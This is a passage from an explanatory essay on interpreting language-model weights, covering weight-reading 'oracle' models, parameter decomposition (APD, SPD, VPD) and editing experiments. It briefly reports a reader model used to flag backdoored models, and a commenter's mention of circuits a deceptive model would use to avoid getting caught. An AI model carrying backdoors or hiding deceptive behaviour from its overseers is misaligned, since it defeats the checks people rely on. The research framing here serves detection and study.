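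Even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Suppose two weights matter only after two-digit numbers, but one makes a closing bracket more likely and the other makes it less likely. They could have identical rules, each with a perfect score. A developer who wanted more closing brackets would have to increase one weight's contribution and reduce the other's, but couldn't tell from the rules which one to increase.

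A rule is more useful for anticipating side effects. If a weight matters only on `import` and `from`, a developer who wants to delete it knows to test import statements first. The rule is a less certain guide to other changes, since the test only deletes weights. Doubling a weight could affect places where deleting it had no effect. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for any negative sum, and the weight contributes 1 to a sum of −0.5. Deleting the weight lowers the sum to −1.5 and leaves the output at zero, but doubling it raises the sum to 0.5 and activates the neuron. The rules also come from text like the training data, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test them on anything else.

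### Can a language model read the weights directly?

Writing a rule requires running the model on a lot of text. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tries to avoid this by training a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to take another model's weights as input. The input models are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one input token, labeled with the matrix it came from.

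Kabra and colleagues first asked the reader to work out what a tiny model would compute. When it had to simulate a whole feed-forward part in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. They found that a classifier could reach 45.1% while ignoring the feed-forward weights, because the residual connection carries the input past them. The reader had learned this shortcut instead of the calculation.

They overcame this by having the reader only multiply vectors by matrices, one matrix per pass, while ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and combined the results. Accuracy on new models rose to 99%. But ordinary code can also multiply matrices, without errors. The result shows that a language model can extract numbers from weights, though explaining a weight's role would require combining many steps, which is the part that failed.

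They then trained a reader to answer simpler questions, such as whether a model has dead neurons, and used its answers to look for backdoors. Its training included no backdoored models. Given a backdoored model and a clean one, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the easiest kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture of four kinds. A threshold that caught 94% of the easiest backdoors also flagged 20% of clean models. When they started training from the reader that could simulate models, the score on the mixture fell from 81% to 73%, so learning to calculate with weights didn't help overall with judging them.

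This reader chooses its answers from a fixed list and describes a whole model, so it can't explain an individual weight. It is also far from working on models people use. Llama 3.2 3B has more than a million times as many weights as the models it reads, and Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in complete matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

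## Do learned weight components give better handles than single weights?

Weight-sparse training makes single weights easier to explain, but it requires training a new model. *Parameter decomposition* rewrites the weights of an ordinary, already trained model as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. If each piece performs a separate step of the computation, a developer could remove or rescale a piece instead of a single weight.

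### From whole-model components to rank-one pieces

*Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), the method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), treats all $N$ weights of a model as one long vector $\theta^*$. It looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Infinitely many sets of vectors have this sum, so APD adds two conditions. The model should use as few components as possible on any input, and each component should be simple. Without the second condition, a single component equal to the whole model would be a perfect solution. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, explains these conditions in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

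Every APD component is as large as the model, so a thousand of them take up a thousand times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because of its computational cost and its sensitivity to training settings. Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

For an input $x$, piece $c$ computes the number $V_c^\top x$ and adds $U_c$, scaled by that number, to the output. $V_c$ is the piece's read direction and $U_c$ is its write direction. In a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768, each piece has 3,840 numbers, while the whole matrix has about 2.4 million.

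A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. In the earlier example, an activation of two numbers stored three features: siblings, money and dates. Suppose the next layer has one neuron for each feature, and one piece that reads the feature's direction and writes to its neuron. If the text mentions siblings, the three pieces write 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The neurons turn negative sums into zero, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 0. Removing all or part of the money and dates pieces leaves this output unchanged, so the layer needs only the siblings piece for this text.

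In that example, each piece is one neuron's incoming weights. In general, a piece's read and write directions can point anywhere, so it usually involves every weight in its matrix, and a map of single weights would show it only as a faint pattern across millions of weights. A piece also depends much less on the choice of coordinates than a single weight does. If someone rotated the residual stream, the read and write directions would rotate with it, and removing the piece would have the same effect.

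### Learning which pieces a text needs

Bushnaq and colleagues developed SPD into *adversarial Parameter Decomposition* (VPD), the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A second neural network predicts each piece's *causal importance* at each token, a number $g$ from 0 to 1. At 1, the piece has to stay. At 0, removing all or part of it should leave the model's predictions as they were. Training tests this by giving each piece a mask $m_c$:

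$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always keeps its full strength, while a piece with $g = 0$ can have any strength from none to full. The main loss is the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the intact model's.

Other loss terms keep the explanation short. One penalises high importance values, so that the network marks few pieces as needed. Another splits up pieces that combine unrelated functions, by making the penalty grow slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a piece is used. Apart from a constant factor, a piece that is fully important at $n$ tokens has a penalty of $n \log_2(1+n)$. The penalty is 25.4 for one piece needed at eight tokens and 18.6 in total for two pieces needed at four tokens each, so splitting lowers the penalty. Whatever the pieces fail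 to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, which always has an importance of zero.

Checking that the model still works when all the unneeded components are removed is not enough to validate a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample that would pass this check. For each training text, one could invent a separate component that produces the right output on that text and mark it as important only there. A final component, never marked as important, would make up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights.

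Suppose a model has a single weight, $y = 2x$, and three training inputs. Its weight can be split into four invented components, 2, 2, 2 and −4, which sum to 2. On the first input, keeping only the first component gives the right answer. The decomposition passes the check, but it is just a lookup table and shows nothing about how the model works. It fails if an unneeded component is allowed to stay, because the first two components add up to a weight of 4, which doubles the answer.

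VPD therefore requires the model to work with *every* combination of unneeded pieces, whether each is present, absent or partly present. This also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of pieces explains the prediction on one text and another set explains the prediction on a second, a model with both sets should still predict correctly on both.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extended SPD to transformers, also trained with every mask set to its importance value, because this helped training converge. A lookup table passes a test that uses these masks, so a good score is weak evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues use the test only as a check, and note that they could get almost perfect scores by training on it.

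There are too many combinations to test them all, so SPD draws the values of $r$ at random, which can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each shift a token's logit, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel, but removing only the 50 negative pieces changes it by 5. VPD adds an adversary, an optimiser that follows the gradient to find the most damaging masks, and trains the pieces to withstand those masks.

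### Ten thousand pieces in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain 28 million weights. They started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

The table shows the model's loss when only some of the pieces remain. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the intact model had used when it reached the same loss.

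| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The needed pieces alone therefore predict text about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. This is enough to explain common behaviour, but a subtle error could easily depend on something the explanation leaves out.

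The main alternative is a *transcoder*, a wider network that imitates a feed-forward part while using few of its units at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward parts with either VPD pieces or transcoders. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units, by all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they matched the training objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, though it did better than the transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

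VPD's advantage in stability is more convincing. Transcoders tend to use all the units they get, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available VPD pieces eightfold, the number needed at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The amount of structure VPD finds therefore depends at least partly on the model rather than on the settings.

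The researchers tested whether the weight components are interpretable by giving a language model several texts on which a component is important and one on which it isn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only after they ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD also works on attention, where a behaviour can be spread over several heads. One query component and one key component, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query components had little effect. A map that scored each head separately would have split this behaviour across several scores.

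### Closing a bracket

In the text `< u , v >`, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after `v`. Two pieces contribute most directly to this prediction, one in the third layer's down projection and one in the fourth's. Removing one piece cut the probability to 0.158, removing the other cut it to 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046. The model shifted much of the lost probability to other closing marks, such as a round bracket.

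This result is more informative than a collapse because the edited model still treated a bracket as open but was less able to distinguish which kind. The two pieces therefore seem to help select the angled one. Removing pieces of the third layer's attention output had a similar effect, raising the probability of a round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. This suggests that attention brings information about the kind of bracket to this point in the text. Removing equally active pieces from the same matrices, and testing the edited model on other text, would show how specific the two pieces are.

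The full explanation is much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce the closing bracket whichever other pieces the adversary kept. They ended up with 158, counting a piece once for each token where the model needed it. Without the adversary, 14 pieces were enough, but this set failed completely once the adversary could bring other pieces back.

The same contrast appeared for "The princess lost her crown". The intact model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A set of six pieces raised this to 0.895 and formed two readable pathways, one that carries the information that a princess is female to the next token and another that promotes a pronoun in response to the verb "lost". But with adversarial masks on the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443.

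The six pieces explain what promotes "her" but leave out the pieces the model needs to suppress other words. This supports the earlier warning about weight-sparse circuits, that a small, readable circuit can do a task without working the way the model does. The small sets can still suggest useful hypotheses. For example, the six pieces for "The prince lost his crown" produced "his" even when the researchers applied them to the princess sentence, so the model may treat "his" as the default and need specific evidence to choose "her".

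### Rewriting what a piece does

A rank-one piece's read direction shows when it acts, and its write direction shows what it adds, whereas a rule for a single weight doesn't show both. Bushnaq and colleagues used this information to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, so that it would follow a colon with "o" in an emoticon but not in an ordinary sentence.

They found six pieces in the third layer's down projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and chose one to edit. They kept its read direction $V_c$ and replaced its write direction $U_c$ with one that promotes "o":

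$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right)V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction in the final vector that raises the logit for "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit needs the minus sign because $V_c^\top x$ is negative when this piece is active. If $V_c^\top x$ is −2 and $\alpha = 3$, the original piece added $-2U_c$ to the stream, and the edit cancels this and adds six units in the direction of "o". If $V_c^\top x$ is zero, the edit doesn't change the output.

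The edit worked and required no training beyond the decomposition. The researchers compared it with LoRA adapters for the same matrix, trained on 10 or 947 short passages to predict "o" while keeping predictions for the surrounding tokens unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on unrelated text.

The adapters trained on 947 passages had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both measures. Those trained on 10 passages did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse on unrelated text. In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire, the company behind VPD, describes the edit's side effects as similarly low but concedes that a performance gap remains. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, calling the example cherry-picked because they looked for a task with a few pieces of its own. They add that the edit's effect passes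 through another layer before it reaches the output, so a better choice of direction might reduce the side effects.

The comparison favours VPD in one respect, because the researchers measured success only at tokens where the edited piece was important. An emoticon that depended on the other five pieces wouldn't count as a failure, even if the model completed it with an ordinary smile. A list of emoticons compiled without the decomposition would be a fairer test. But the adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the edited piece to find the adapters' training passages.

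### Removing German with one number

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up on the same model and decomposition, gives a stronger result. The post was written at Goodfire using the company's tools. Its experiment aimed to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English. It trained only a piece's multiplier, which is 1 in the original model, instead of editing the piece by hand.

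The experiment first trained the multipliers of the 16 pieces that ranked highest for German. This also damaged French, Spanish and Italian because, according to automatically generated labels, 13 of the 16 pieces were about foreign text in general. Only one label mentioned German alone, and the experiment then trained that piece's multiplier by itself.

Four German tokens were enough to raise the loss on German to 10.83, the loss from giving every token the same probability, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. Saving 28 tokens has very little practical value, and the author calls the comparison partly "cheating" because the decomposition and the labels had already used German text.

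The effect on other languages is more important. The training objective protected only English, because the author forgot to specify the others. With 2,048 German tokens, LoRA adapters usually did serious damage to French, Spanish and Italian, while the best single-multiplier solutions left French and Spanish almost unchanged. An adapter confined to the same matrix as the German piece still damaged all three languages. The side effects therefore depended on the particular direction changed within the matrix, as well as on the choice of matrix.

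The edit did harm the model's Italian, and the texts that activate the component suggested that it wasn't purely German. The author could correct a bad selection because the label was readable, but the label was slightly wrong.

The edit also left the model's knowledge of German in place. Training had made the multiplier negative, so the piece now pushed predictions in the wrong direction. A model that had never learned German would probably do better than chance by favouring common tokens. Anyone with access to the weights could restore the lost ability by setting the multiplier back to 1. The edit is therefore a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge, though it is promising for steering the model if intermediate multipliers have intermediate effects.

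These two experiments show that a learned component can act as a handle in a small model, but they compared it only with LoRA, so they don't show that it is a better handle than selected single weights. A direct comparison would select weights using a map that contrasts German with other languages, train a multiplier for that set, and measure the damage to French, Spanish and Italian when both methods impair German equally.

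### How robust are the pieces?

VPD's main claim is that the model can do without any combination of the unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the adversary more steps to find harmful masks.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives the tokens that the intact model would choose less than half the probability that the intact model gives them, on a geometric average. At 40.2, its predictions are far worse than random guessing, because a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces ruin the model.

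Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a model with superposition, inactive pieces leave a little noise that normally cancels out, but an adversary can remove all the noise of one sign, as in the example with 100 pieces. They made the adversary use the same masks for a batch of 128 passages so it couldn't tune them to each passage. The collapse under this restriction suggests real flaws in the decomposition. But the adversary still had at least 39,000 masks to tune, so some of the damage may be specific to those passages. Applying the same masks to a new batch would show whether the damage carries over to other passages.

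How much robustness a developer needs depends on how many pieces the edit removes. Removing one piece is unlikely to hit a combination that took 320 steps to find, but the risk is greater when removing hundreds, for example to erase a subject.

The explanations are incomplete in another way as well. To show how pieces affect one another, Bushnaq and colleagues draw *attribution graphs*, in which the strength of an arrow from piece $c'$ to piece $c$ is

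$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is a piece's activation, $g$ is its importance, and the star means that the gradient leaves out effects that pass through other pieces. Like other gradient scores, this one can miss inputs that can substitute for each other. The graph also can't be used to compute predictions, because it records how strongly one piece influenced another on a given text, not the function that connects them.

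### Objections and scale

SPD and VPD can split a weight matrix into separate pieces even when there are more features than dimensions, because they compare the model's final predictions. In the siblings example, removing two pieces changes the matrix's output from (1, −0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0, 0), but the neurons turn both results into (1, 0, 0), so those two pieces don't count as needed. If the methods compared the matrix's outputs instead, all three would count. A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that with more features than dimensions the method can only return the whole matrix, since the matrix is a linear map and the pieces must add up to it. That objection holds wherever nothing later in the model discards the difference in the matrix's output.

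Another commenter objected that VPD relies on each piece mattering for few tokens, while the most important circuits, such as those a deceptive model would use to avoid getting caught, may be active on many. Bushnaq's team replied that VPD had found the pieces for attending to recent tokens, even though the model uses them almost everywhere. The team conceded that several circuits in one layer would be hard to separate if the model used all of them on every token. This seems a serious limit for broad tendencies such as sycophancy or caution, which may not switch on and off neatly from one token to the next.

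The small size of the model is a more immediate problem. In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", though in the paper they expect it to need further improvement. The published dimensions of the network that predicts causal importance imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they decomposed. That ratio may not hold for larger models, but Llama 3.2 3B is already almost fifty times the size of their model.

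The day after the paper appeared online, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) claimed in *SVD and VPD* to have run the full method on a model with 13 billion parameters. The claim needs independent confirmation, including a test of how well the learned components withstand an adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only on a chosen subset of text might take much less computation. They also propose applying VPD to the weight changes from fine-tuning. A developer could then look for the sharing mistake by decomposing the model on arithmetic stories alone, or by decomposing only the changes from the last round of training. But the experiments so far can't show whether this would work, because the researcher who ran the German experiment describes the 67-million-parameter model as bad at almost everything. A model that can barely continue a paragraph isn't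 useful for studying why a more capable one leaves Greg out.
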